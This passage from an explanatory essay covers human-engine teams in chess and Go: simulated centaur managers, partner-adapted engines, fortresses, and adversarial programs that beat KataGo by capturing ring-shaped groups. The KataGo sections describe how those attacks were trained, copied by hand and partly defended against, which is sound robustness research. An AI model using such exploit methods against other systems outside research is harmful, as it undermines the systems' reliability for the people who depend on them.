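Decisive games are more common at lower levels. In the forum thread *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE* (2021), a contributor with a large game database put the draw rate at close to 60 per cent after excluding very weak players, and above 95 per cent among the strongest thousand or so. But weaker players differ in how much they use engines, so their results are weak evidence of what a human adds to a fully used engine.

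A finer scoring system could recover some of the lost information. In November 2025 Nickel helped launch a 13-player tournament to test a system devised by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist. Under Rutar's system a win counts 5–0 and an even draw 2–2, but a draw in which one side finishes with extra material can count 3–1. The results could separate players who now tie, but they couldn't measure synergy because no engine takes part without a human.

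### How the champions describe their work

Leonardo Ljubičić of Croatia won the 28th world championship although his rating in ordinary chess was only about 2200. In the interview *Better than an engine* (Fischer, 2016), he said that humans contribute by choosing a suitable opening and by steering the engine towards or away from certain types of position. He warned against leaving an engine alone for hours and then accepting its choice. He preferred to watch the search, and he used a function that makes the engine analyse its next-best move, because engines discard many moves early. He also advised players to keep to one or two engines whose weaknesses they knew. He said that a 2200-rated player would not do well if he had to judge between the moves of several 3300-rated "players".

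Ljubičić used this method to beat Zdeněk Straka in the final. He searched Straka's past games for an opening he could exploit, and from the first move he aimed for a position that arose on move 21. He had not analysed that position fully and relied on a positional hunch, based on White's active pieces and the black king stuck in the centre. At move 30 the engines ranked a rook move first. Ljubičić noticed that their evaluation didn't improve as they searched deeper, took this as a sign that White needed another plan, and moved his king instead. He then spent "many sleepless nights" looking for a clear win, which the engines' calculations gradually provided. The rook move might also have won, so the result does not prove that the override was necessary.

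Edwards (2023) makes similar claims in *Human Champion of Computer Chess*. He denies that the best computers simply prevailed, and describes his new opening moves and long manoeuvres as "computer checked but human inspired and directed". His clearest examples predate neural-network engines. In one game, engines of the time recommended castling, which kept an extra pawn but led to an endgame that Black could hold with a blockade. Edwards found a rook move that led to a different endgame, which he won. In a 2017 game, he played a bishop move that engines had overlooked because it appeared to lose a piece at low search depth. He had prepared the move well before the game.

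Edwards's main example from the new era was his game against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final. He planned to provoke Black into advancing a pawn to a square where it would weaken Black's position. By his account, 37 moves of manoeuvring brought the pawn only part of the way. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried another plan, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves. Edwards (2023) wrote in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that slow manoeuvring of this kind within fixed pawn structures may be humans' main remaining hope.

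Both accounts are first-hand, from players who know their engines well, and the game records confirm the moves. But the players chose the examples, and neither player says how often his guidance wasted time or led to a worse move. Fischer (2016), in *A 30 month tournament*, took the continuing success of leading players as proof that correspondence chess is more than copying engine moves. That success could also come from better computers, more hours of computing or fewer clerical errors.

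### Could more computing replace the human?

Some experienced players think that humans now contribute little. In the 2021 thread, Ham estimated that human input in top-level ICCF games was already "99% eliminated", apart from the choice of opening. Another contributor, Uri Blass, doubted that anyone, even with a newer engine, could keep the draw rate below 90 per cent against Stockfish 10 running for eight hours per move. On this view, steering saves computing time, and a player with enough computing time does not need to steer.

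The Günes game fits that view, since Stockfish needed only a few more minutes to find the win unaided. Extra time may not always be enough, though, because the number of continuations grows so fast with depth that an engine may not find a 40-move plan even if it runs for weeks. The two sides therefore disagree about how much computing a human's suggestions can replace, and how often a position comes up in which no practical amount of computing would replace them, but neither side has measured this.

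Software has begun to take over another human task, choosing between engines, as the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in 2024 in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*. In his account, the human's main job in centaur chess was to decide which program to trust when programs disagreed, until single engines became so strong that this no longer made sense. Differences in how modern engines work have since made the choice useful again, but a program now makes it. His example is a system by the researcher Tom Zahavy and colleagues, who combined up to ten decision-making systems trained for different strategies, starting from AlphaZero. It played better than AlphaZero alone.

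This shows that a team of programs can benefit from its members' differences without a human to choose between them. The comparison was with AlphaZero, not a centaur, so it doesn't show whether the program chooses better than a skilled human would. It also leaves out opening preparation, which Ljubičić and Ham both regard as a human contribution.

### An experiment that would decide it

The fair test missing from the PAL/CSS events could settle this dispute too. Two entrants would have equal equipment and thinking time, but only one would have a human partner. Both would play the same opponent from the same unbalanced openings, in which one side starts with a clear advantage, and they would take each side in turn. McShane (2022), in *Lengthy Correspondence*, notes that the Top Chess Engine Championship already uses risky, unbalanced openings to avoid too many draws.

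Such openings make the human's effect much easier to detect. If an engine defending alone from a difficult position loses half its games, and a human partner would prevent half of those losses, then about 30 games with the human and 30 without would put the difference at twice its standard error, compared with the 2,400 games needed when nearly every game is drawn. The real effect could be much smaller, which would require more games.

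Two additions would address the sceptics' claim. The first is to repeat the engine-only games with two, four and eight times the computing time, which would show how much extra time the engine needs to match the human's contribution. The second is to enter a simple program that plays out several promising lines and starts a new search at the end of each. If it did as well as the centaur, the benefit would come from the procedure and not from human judgement about which lines to explore.

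The ICCF is unlikely to run the test in its own tournaments. When Larry Kaufman suggested compulsory bad openings as a way to reduce draws, Ham replied that they would never be popular, because players would have to suffer the consequences for about a year. A test with assigned openings would also leave out the choice of opening, which may be where humans now contribute most. Measuring that contribution would require a second series with free choice of openings, in which a human and an automatic program had the same computers and the same time to prepare.

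## Simulated teams of a human-like player and an engine

A fair test of the human partner needs more games than people will play, but a program that imitates a human can play thousands. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein built a simulated team from two neural networks, with Maia as the human-like player and Leela as the engine.

Maia predicts which move a human of a given strength would play. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used the same kind of network as AlphaZero and Leela but trained it on human games from Lichess. They made nine versions, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Maia does no search, because it is meant to predict a likely move rather than find the best one. A weakened engine would have been a poor substitute, because when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested Stockfish at 15 search depths, the stronger versions generally predicted human moves better,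 even those of weak players.

Shoresh and Loewenstein paired the 1900 version of Maia with Leela, which had learned only by playing against itself and also played without search. Each network recommends a move. When the recommendations differ, a third component, the manager, picks one. The manager can't propose another move, and the partners can't exchange reasons, so the design isolates the part of a centaur's work that involves deciding which partner to trust in a given position.

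The simulations compared four kinds of manager, each of which chooses between the two players' moves. The random manager is a control for the effect of mixing two styles without judgement. The expert manager is another chess engine, which evaluates both moves and picks the one it rates higher. The trained manager starts without chess expertise and learns from the results of games through reinforcement learning. The oracle can simulate how the game would continue after each move, including the opponent's replies, so its performance is an upper limit on what choosing between the two moves could achieve.

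### Equal partners

Each team played 1,000 test games against an engine. The score is the average number of points per game. The last column below uses the Elo formula to turn each score into a rating difference from Maia playing alone.

| Player or manager | Score | Rating difference from Maia |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 | −36 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 | 0 |
| Expert manager | 0.4775 | +55 |
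| Expert manager with deeper search | 0.501 | +71 |
| Trained manager | 0.5435 | +101 |
| Oracle | 0.799 | +311 |

Maia, the better of the two partners, scores 0.3995 alone, so a team that reliably scores higher shows synergy. With 1,000 games for each score, chance could produce a difference of up to about 0.045 between two scores. The expert manager's gain of 0.078 is well above that limit, but the further gain of 0.0235 from deeper search could be due to chance. The trained manager's lead of 0.0425 over the best expert is close to the limit.

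The trained manager provides clearer evidence of synergy than an expert manager does. An expert manager can play chess itself, so a strict test would also compare the team with the expert playing its own moves. The trained manager only chooses between its partners' moves, yet the team scored 0.144 higher than the better partner alone.

### Why a stronger judge hardly helps

Shoresh and Loewenstein think the expert engine probably doesn't choose better, even though it sees further ahead, because of the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of experts to overestimate what others can do. The engine evaluates a move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, but Maia and Leela will play it.

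Suppose move A wins only if the team then finds three difficult moves in a row, and any slip loses. If the team finds each move 70 per cent of the time, A is worth 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. Move B keeps a modest advantage from which the team scores 0.6 on average. A judge that would find all three moves values A at 1 and chooses it. Deeper search only makes the judge more certain of A, because it lacks information about the team, not the position.

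This problem should be smaller in a real centaur. Nearly all of the team's later moves are the engine's first choices, so a strong engine's evaluation is close to the right one.

The trained manager avoids the problem because it learns from the results of games that the team has played. To study how it decides, Shoresh and Loewenstein measured how much weight the network's attention mechanism put on the squares involved in each partner's recommended move, over 10,000 positions. These squares received no more weight than those of random legal moves or of moves suggested by Stockfish. This suggests that the manager chooses based on which partner is more reliable in that kind of position, rather than by comparing the merits of the two moves, although researchers dispute how well attention shows what a network uses.

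The positions in which the manager preferred Maia differed somewhat from those in which it preferred Leela. They came later in the game, after 50 moves by the two sides together instead of 39. The team was ahead by an average of 5.5 points of material (a pawn counts as 1 and a queen as 9), compared with 1 point in the Leela positions. The opponent also had fewer legal moves. These differences were small relative to the variation between positions, and no single feature could identify when to trust Maia.

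Combining the features in a second network worked better. This network learned to copy the manager's choices from only 15 such features and scored 0.47. A simple weighted sum of the features chose the same partner every time and produced no synergy. If human centaurs rely on a combination like the network's, they may be unable to state it as a rule. That would also be a problem for selective overriding, which requires a person to recognise the right type of position during the game.

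### Unequal partners

A team of equal partners is a poor model of a human paired with a modern engine. When Shoresh and Loewenstein repeated the experiment with unequal teams, they found little synergy at the first level of inequality and none at greater levels. The oracle could still improve on the stronger partner's play by assigning a few decisive moves to the weaker one.

These moves are hard to find because they are rare. A manager that learns from results will have very few examples of games in which trusting the weaker partner helped, and by the break-even rule, wrong guesses in the other positions can easily outweigh the gains. Ciancarini and Pareschi had only argued that human intervention loses its value as the machine's advantage grows. These measured scores show the same decline, though for a simulated human.

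A few moves can nevertheless decide many games. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) studied the opposite case, in which a strong engine helps a weak one. Two copies of Stockfish, both set to a rating of 1500, played each other, and White could receive a limited number of moves from a copy set to 3190. White scored about 0.51 without help. One strong move at a random moment left the score at 0.51, and five at random moments raised it to only 0.585. One strong move at a well-chosen moment raised it to 0.705, and two raised it to 0.822.

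Keren's method compares the expected benefit of intervening now with that of waiting for a better chance, and it learned to estimate both from 100,000 recorded games. It depends on a helper far stronger than the player, which can estimate how much a move would gain. A manager looking for the weaker partner's rare good ideas has no such helper to judge them, and if it did, the team could let that helper play instead.

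### How much potential is left?

Given the oracle's 0.799, better managers may be able to gain a great deal. Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that the potential for synergy is high and persists even in very unequal teams. Some of this potential is probably out of reach, because the oracle can simulate the opponent and pick a move that happens to work against that particular engine, even if the move is no better in general. No human partner has this information during a game.

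Knowing how a game will turn out raises the score even when two moves are equally good. If each move independently wins half the time and loses the other half, a player who could see both outcomes in advance would win 75 per cent of the games. Keren measured a milder version of this effect. When the program could play out two versions of the game, one with the strong move at the first suitable moment and one with it at the next, and count only the better result, the score rose from 0.705 to 0.743. That gain came from one such choice per game, whereas the oracle has many. The size of the effect in Shoresh and Loewenstein's experiment depends on how much chance affected the games, but 0.799 is best read as an upper limit that no realistic manager would reach.

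Leela's lack of search is a second reason for caution. An engine that plays straight from its network will miss tactics that even a short search would find, and much of Maia's value may have come from avoiding these mistakes. That also explains how a 1900-level imitation of human play could outscore the kind of network that beats grandmasters. Centaurs in real tournaments use engines that search, so the human has far fewer such mistakes to correct.

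No real people took part. Maia matches just over half of human moves, from an average of more than 30 legal ones, which is better than other engines of its time. Shoresh and Loewenstein checked whether it still played like a human in the unusual positions that a mixed team reaches. In 10,000 disagreements with Leela, Maia more often recommended captures, checks and castling, which human players are known to favour. It did not show the human reluctance to move pieces backwards. This is only indirect evidence of how human its play is, because Maia was compared with Leela and not with people in the same positions. Maia also has no clock to manage. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) notes that earlier engines did not model how long humans think or when they resign.

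The simulation could also understate what people can do. The human in a centaur team can analyse a disputed position for several minutes, combine ideas from both sides or steer the opening towards familiar ground, whereas Maia offers one move and has no further influence. Shoresh and Loewenstein acknowledge that the original centaurs probably used more sophisticated methods than choosing between two recommendations.

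### Engines that adapt to a weaker partner

If a strong judge makes mistakes because it ignores who will continue the game, an engine that accounts for its partner's weaknesses should be a better teammate. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) had already tested this idea in two team formats.

In the tag team format, a coin toss before every move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and the partners are not allowed to consult each other. In hand and brain, the strong partner (the brain) names a type of piece and the weak partner (the hand) chooses a move with it. Hand and brain is also popular among human players. Hikaru Nakamura has said that, as the brain, he often picks a slightly inferior option because it suits a weaker partner better.

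Both teams used the 1100 version of Maia, which plays like someone in about the bottom fifth of Lichess users. One team had Leela as its strong partner. This time Leela did search, and Hamade and colleagues estimated its rating at about 3050. The other team had one of three adapted engines:

- The tree engine adds search to Maia, so it explores the continuations that a weak player would be likely to choose.
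- The expector looks two moves ahead. In the tag team it considers all four combinations of who might make those moves, predicts what each player would do, and picks the move with the best average winning chances.
- The attuned engine is a copy of Leela with further training on games between teams of Leela and Maia.

The table shows each engine's score against Leela, first when both are partnered with Maia and then in ordinary chess.

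| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

All three adapted engines beat Leela as teammates but lost heavily to it on their own. The tree engine scored only about one point per 200 games against Leela, yet it was the best partner in hand and brain. Being weaker does not by itself make an engine a better teammate, as the last row shows. Each figure is based on 1,000 to 10,000 games, so the winning margins are well beyond chance.

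In its tag-team games, the expector played slightly weaker moves than Leela, but its partner played better moves than Leela's partner. The expector lost an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning probability per move, 0.21 more than Leela's 1.16. Its partner lost 3.37 points per move, 0.84 less than the 4.21 lost by Leela's partner.

Part of the expector's 66.5 per cent score came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team. Hamade and colleagues tested a version that only tried to exploit the opposing Maia, which scored 62.5 per cent, and one that only tried to make things easier for its own partner, which scored 57 per cent. Helping a partner is therefore an advantage by itself, but a smaller one than the 66.5 per cent score. Centaurs would seldom get the rest of the gain, because their opponents rarely let a weak player choose half their moves.

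The results show which engine is the better partner when the rules require each team to include a weak player, Maia. They do not show synergy, because a team that gives half its moves to a player this weak would almost certainly lose to Leela playing alone.

The adapted engines also relied on having the partner they were designed for. In hand and brain, the attuned engine's score fell from 55 to 37.5 per cent when its partner was Maia 1900 instead of Maia 1100. Engines designed for the stronger partner adjusted better to the weaker one, still scoring between 51 and 57 per cent. Hamade and colleagues suggest that engines designed for the weaker partner take more risks to set traps, which fail against better players. In the tag team, the expector and the attuned engine both fell to 44 per cent with a weakened Stockfish as their partner, although it was about as strong as Maia 1100. An engine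 therefore has to match its partner's style as well as its level.

A rough model of the partner can still be useful. Hamade and colleagues paired the expector with imitations of 23 individual Lichess players rated between 1400 and 1900, but the expector modelled each partner using the nearest general version of Maia. Its median score was 53.3 per cent, and it was clearly ahead of Leela in 18 of the 23 cases.

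Later work applied the tag-team method to language models, again with programs as partners. West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, trained a model on school mathematics while a weaker model wrote randomly chosen parts of each solution. Within 20 training updates, the stronger model had stopped using a notation that its partner did not know, and it remained the more accurate of the two. Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used harder competition problems. Their model kept 99.8 per cent of its solo score when it alternated steps with a weaker model, while a model given ordinary training kept 94.3 per cent. The two scored about the same when working alone.

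### Tests with people

Hamade and colleagues named experiments with human players as the natural next step. The closest so far comes from Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, who asked which single move an assistant should play for a person who will then continue alone. Let Q(s, a) be the person's expected score after move a in position s, if the person plays the rest of the game, and V(s) the expected score without help. The gain from the intervention is

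gain = Q(s, a) − V(s)

and the best move is the one with the highest Q. Stockfish instead picks the move that would be best if perfect play followed. Narayanan and colleagues estimated Q and V with a network trained on 256 million positions from human games, which takes the player's rating into account.

In simulations from 500,000 random positions, the human-centred move did better than Stockfish's at every level. The advantage was just over 2 percentage points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 points for those rated 2400. It disappeared once the assistant was making about half the moves for simulated players rated 800, or about 5 per cent of the moves for those rated 2400. The more moves the assistant makes, the less the rest of the game depends on the human, and the more accurate Stockfish's assumption of strong play becomes. This supports the view that the curse of knowledge matters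 little in a centaur that accepts most of its engine's moves.

Then 20 club players played 600 games, each starting just after a move by a human, by Stockfish or by the human-centred method. Players rated below 2000 scored significantly better after the human-centred move than after either alternative. The weakest group scored more than 35 percentage points higher after it than after Stockfish's move. The strongest players, rated 2000 to 2400, scored equally well after these two moves. The researchers had chosen positions in which they expected a difference of at least 20 points, so these figures do not describe typical positions. The experiment confirms that the best advice depends on who has to follow it up, but because the players could not reject the move, it does not show whether people know when to take advice.

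In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), twenty-one club players rated from 400 to 2200 played hand and brain with the 1500 version of Maia. They decided before each turn whether to name the piece or choose the move. They were not told how strong their partner was and had to judge this from four short practice positions and the game itself. Over more than 1,100 decisions, they mostly kept the role they had, and the quality of play tended to be lower after they switched. Switching may not have caused the decline, since players could have changed roles because the position was already difficult. In interviews, many said that naming the piece gave them more control than choosing the move. Their choices also depended on how strong they thought their partner was.

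## Positions that strong engines misjudge

Both chess and Go have positions in which an engine much stronger than any person makes a game-losing mistake that an ordinary player could see. These positions are the best argument for letting a person overrule the engine, because selective overriding could work in them.

### Fortresses in chess

A chess fortress is a position in which one side has far more material but no way to make progress, so correct play ends in a draw. ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* gives an example in which White is far behind and can draw only by giving up a bishop with check on a4. After the black king takes it, White advances pawns to b3, c4, d5 and e6, each with check, so Black never has time to open the position. A last pawn move to f5 closes the position. White's pawns now form an unbroken line across the board, with a black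 pawn directly in front of each. No black piece can get through, so Black can't win despite the extra material.

People can find this draw, but engines playing White choose a different first move and lose. Black can move pieces around behind the wall for 50 moves before White can claim a draw, which is usually far beyond the search horizon, so the engine's estimate still reflects Black's extra material. The bishop sacrifice increases that material lead, so the engine ranks it below losing moves that keep the bishop. A person who notices that no piece can cross the wall doesn't need to search.

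A wrong evaluation matters only if it leads to a wrong move. In 1979 David Levy, an International Master, had a queen against a far-advanced pawn in a game with the program Chess 4.8. The program evaluated its position as lost but defended perfectly and drew, according to ChessBase. A human partner could have corrected the evaluation but not improved the play. In the locked position, the misjudgement leads White to lose a game that could have been drawn. An engine that is ahead in material can also err by trading into a fortress when another line would have won.

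In 2021 the Icelandic grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested Leela's networks on positions in which only one move lets the defender reach a fortress. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, cite this work as evidence that modern engines still misjudge some positions, although such positions are becoming rarer. They add that people can solve most of these positions even though they are much weaker players.

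Their remedy was the team of AlphaZero players that Cowen used as an example of software replacing the human in a centaur. They argue that a single AlphaZero settles on one of many good ways to play, and that this way may fail in positions its training games never reached. They trained one network to act as several players, with an extra input that selects the player. One player was rewarded only for results. The others also earned a reward for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate, and this reward fell to zero once the two differed enough.

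The team solved significantly more puzzles than AlphaZero on five difficult sets, including a set of positions named after the physicist Roger Penrose, the best known of which is a fortress. One of the scores counted a puzzle as solved if any player found the answer, so it is an upper limit, like the oracle's score in Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulations. Zahavy and colleagues also tested methods that choose a player without knowing the answer. In ordinary games, the best single player was 30 rating points stronger than AlphaZero. When a program chose between players, the team was 50 points stronger, which is equivalent to scoring 57 per cent against AlphaZero.

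More recent evidence on fortresses is limited. The chess network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) found the only drawing move in one fortress and correctly evaluated the position as drawn, but a single position is weak evidence of how often it would succeed. In the forum discussion *generalisation isn't actually that important*, one contributor said that fortress detection had not been worth the extra complexity in Stockfish, and thought a slightly weaker version of the engine could fix the problem. There appears to be no published test of the 2026 versions of Stockfish or Leela on a large set of fortresses.

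If the contributor is right, fortresses rarely decide games between engines, since a fix that won more games than it lost would have been worth adding. A human partner who watches for fortresses would therefore rarely need to intervene.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a leading open-source Go engine, learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did.

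Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program called an adversary solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could feed positions to that network but could not inspect the network's internal numbers.

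The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost every game. They repeated the training against the protected engine and got a different adversary with a much more serious attack.

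KataGo's search strength depends on its number of visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that 128 visits are enough for superhuman play. The new adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games at 10 million visits, where KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

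The adversary plays badly by normal standards. In one typical game, KataGo estimated its winning chances at above 90 per cent before move 10. The adversary then built a small group that looked certain to be captured, and KataGo's stones formed a ring around it. Over more than 100 moves, the adversary surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo could have saved its stones with simple moves until move 189, but after that it lost the ring and the game. In most of the adversary's wins, KataGo's estimate of its chances stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

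The engine misjudges whether a ring-shaped group is safe. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that engines have difficulty evaluating these groups and that the groups rarely occur in normal play. A later experiment supports the idea that the shape itself causes the error. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, built a position on a small board that Black was winning, but their engine gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate for White fell to 1.7 per cent, correctly favouring Black.

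More search corrects some of these errors but not all. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to save the game. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. They then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. He is a strong amateur, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. Without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against a custom version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the KGS Go server. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, a head start with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He beat standard KataGo and another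 engine, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. Other people have since used the attack against several more engines.

### Strength that goes in a circle

A Go novice on the team beat this adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, where it ranked at about beginner level. It thus loses to novices but beats KataGo, which beats professionals, although in 2026 the leading professional Shin Jin-seo won a match against KataGo with a two-stone handicap.

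Elo ratings can't describe this circle because they rank every player on a single scale. A 97 per cent score against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 600 rating points, which would make the adversary far stronger than any human. A rating predicts results against the usual range of opponents and is much less useful for predicting results against one trained to find a single weakness.

Wang and colleagues' results contradict some researchers' earlier argument that circles of this kind disappear as Go players get stronger. Chess may be different. More elaborate ways of choosing training opponents gave Zahavy and colleagues' team little benefit, and they suggest this may be because chess players can be ranked in a single order of strength. Wang and colleagues did not test their attack on chess engines, so the KataGo result doesn't show that Stockfish or Leela has a weakness of similar size.

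### Attempts to repair the engine

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded to the attack by starting 0.08 per cent of the engine's training games from positions with these rings. By May 2023, the original adversary no longer won, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. After further training against the improved engine, however, the adversary won 47 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

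Tseng and colleagues then tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. The transformer should have helped if KataGo misjudged rings because it processed the board too locally.

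| Engine | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Adversary's training computing, as a share of the engine's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| The same | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on rings for longer | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| The same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
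| The same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All the adversaries in the table won by capturing ring-shaped groups. The defences made attacks harder, especially when the engine searched more. After the nine rounds, a newly trained adversary won 81 per cent of games when the engine used 512 visits, but 4 per cent when it used 4,096. The nine rounds also made the engine slightly weaker in normal play, and it won about a third of its games against the original KataGo. Training the transformer's adversary took more computing in total than training the transformer, but most of that was for the adversary's earlier training against KataGo.

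Tseng and colleagues also found a new attack, the "gift", in which KataGo needlessly offers two stones and then cannot take one back because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attack beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but it succeeded much less often when KataGo searched more.

Pelrine again copied several of the attacks by hand. He beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with one form of the ring attack, although another form took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. He also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits, where it had won two of three games against professionals.

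Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixes the two designs. On 24 existing games by the original adversary, their measure of the attack's chance of success fell from 70 to 24 per cent. Accuracy at recognising ladders (chases that zigzag across the whole board) rose from 59 to 80 per cent. But they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. KataGo's first defence stopped the original adversary but failed against a retrained one, so the mixed network could too.

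In September 2026 the volunteers who run KataGo's public training were using transformer networks. No published work appears to have tested whether these networks resist ring attacks, and Tseng and colleagues' results give no reason to assume that they do.

### Would a human partner help?

In principle, a human who took over only in these positions would produce synergy. Let f be the share of games that the engine would lose because of its blind spot, and c the chance that the human notices in time and saves the game. Suppose that the engine would win all its other games, and let w be the chance that the human ruins one of them by intervening. For the team to do better than the engine alone, the break-even rule for overrides then requires

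fc > (1 − f)w

Against the ring adversary, f is about 0.97. A human who saved half of those games and ruined one in ten of the others would raise the score from about 3 per cent to 51 per cent. Against ordinary opponents, f might be one in 1,000. A human who saved half of those games would then improve the score only if they ruined fewer than one in 2,000 of the others, because of the same base-rate problem. The case for a human partner is therefore much stronger when an opponent deliberately looks for the engine's weaknesses.

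Nobody appears to have tested such a team. The closest work is by Tseng and colleagues, who call an engine "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could never take over during a game and consistently get a substantially better result. They conclude that none of their engines meets this standard, because an amateur could defend against the attacks practically every time. For the ring attacks in the table, the amateur only needs to capture the small group inside the ring before the ring itself is captured. They based their conclusion on analysis of the games and did not run an experiment in which amateurs took over.

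The definition also leaves out the hardest part of the human's job, which is deciding when to take over. It assumes that an all-knowing observer tells the person when to do so. Tseng and colleagues explain that without this help, a person would have to anticipate the engine's failures, which is often unrealistic, or play better than the engine throughout.

A Go player may well notice a ring attack without a warning, because Go players learn early to judge whether a surrounded group can survive, and in the game described above the danger built up for over 100 moves. Wang and colleagues thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might find the saving moves. But that was the opinion of an expert who already knew how the game ended. A partner during the game would see the engine rate its own win as almost certain. In games on the research team's website, *Adversarial policies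 in Go*, the engine's estimated chance of winning stays high for many moves after its loss has become unavoidable. A partner who had learned to trust the engine might see the threat and assume that the engine had an answer.

KataGo's history also suggests that people can miss the problem. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the engine since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their adversary did. Rings rarely arise in normal games, so few users would have had the chance to notice it.

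To settle the question, researchers could have Go players who had never heard of the attack supervise KataGo in a mix of ordinary games and games against the adversary, without telling them which was which. The researchers would count the games the players saved and the games they spoiled. Comparing these players with a second group, told about the weakness in advance, would show how much of the benefit depends on the warning.

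### Could another program do the same job?

Once people know about a weakness, they can try to correct it without relying on a human partner during play. Training has worked well against fixed attacks, and Tseng and colleagues think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go engine completely. A separate program could also detect ring-shaped groups and either signal the engine or let a specialised network choose the move.

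A network trained on many games won by the early-passing attack can judge them far better than KataGo does, even if it is not strong at Go. Near the end of these games, KataGo's prediction of the final score was typically wrong by more than 200 points, while the adversary's much smaller network was wrong by about two.

Adding a second ordinary Go engine would be less useful, since several independently trained engines share the ring weakness. Chess engines differ more from one another. In *Chess AI* (2021), Stockfish 14 solved an endgame study called Plaskett's Puzzle much more efficiently than Leela did. The puzzle tests deep calculation, not fortresses, but the result shows that one engine can find what another misses.

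A detector or a specialised network protects only against weaknesses that someone has already found. A human partner could in theory catch an unknown one, which is the strongest remaining reason to keep human overrides. But programs may be better than people at finding new weaknesses. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the engine to resist them, so the researchers recommend developing more efficient ways to search for attacks.

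## Professional Go since AlphaGo

Professional Go players are not allowed to consult an engine during a game, so they can benefit from engines only by studying with them beforehand. Go is well suited to studying these benefits because superhuman engines arrived suddenly and archives record the moves of major games played before and after.

Before 2016, Go programs were far weaker than professionals. In March of that year, Lee Sedol, a former world champion from South Korea, played DeepMind's AlphaGo in Seoul. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) recounts that he and other experts expected him to win all five games. He lost 4–1. In May 2017 Ke Jie, China's best player, lost 3–0 to an improved version of AlphaGo. Neither match was played with a handicap. By early 2019 another engine, ELF OpenGo, had won all 20 of its games against four professionals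 from the world's top 30, according to Facebook AI (2019).

### What an engine shows its user

Professionals used to study by replaying games with colleagues and arguing over where the loser had gone wrong. AlphaGo changed this little at first, because DeepMind did not release the program. DeepMind published games, including 50 that AlphaGo had played against itself, but the game records contained only the moves.

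Engines that anyone could run became available in 2017. With an analysis program such as Lizzie, a player can open any position and see several candidate moves, each with the engine's estimate of the winning chances and its predicted continuation. The program also shows how much playing a different move would lower that estimate. The player can then try that move and see the engine's reply.

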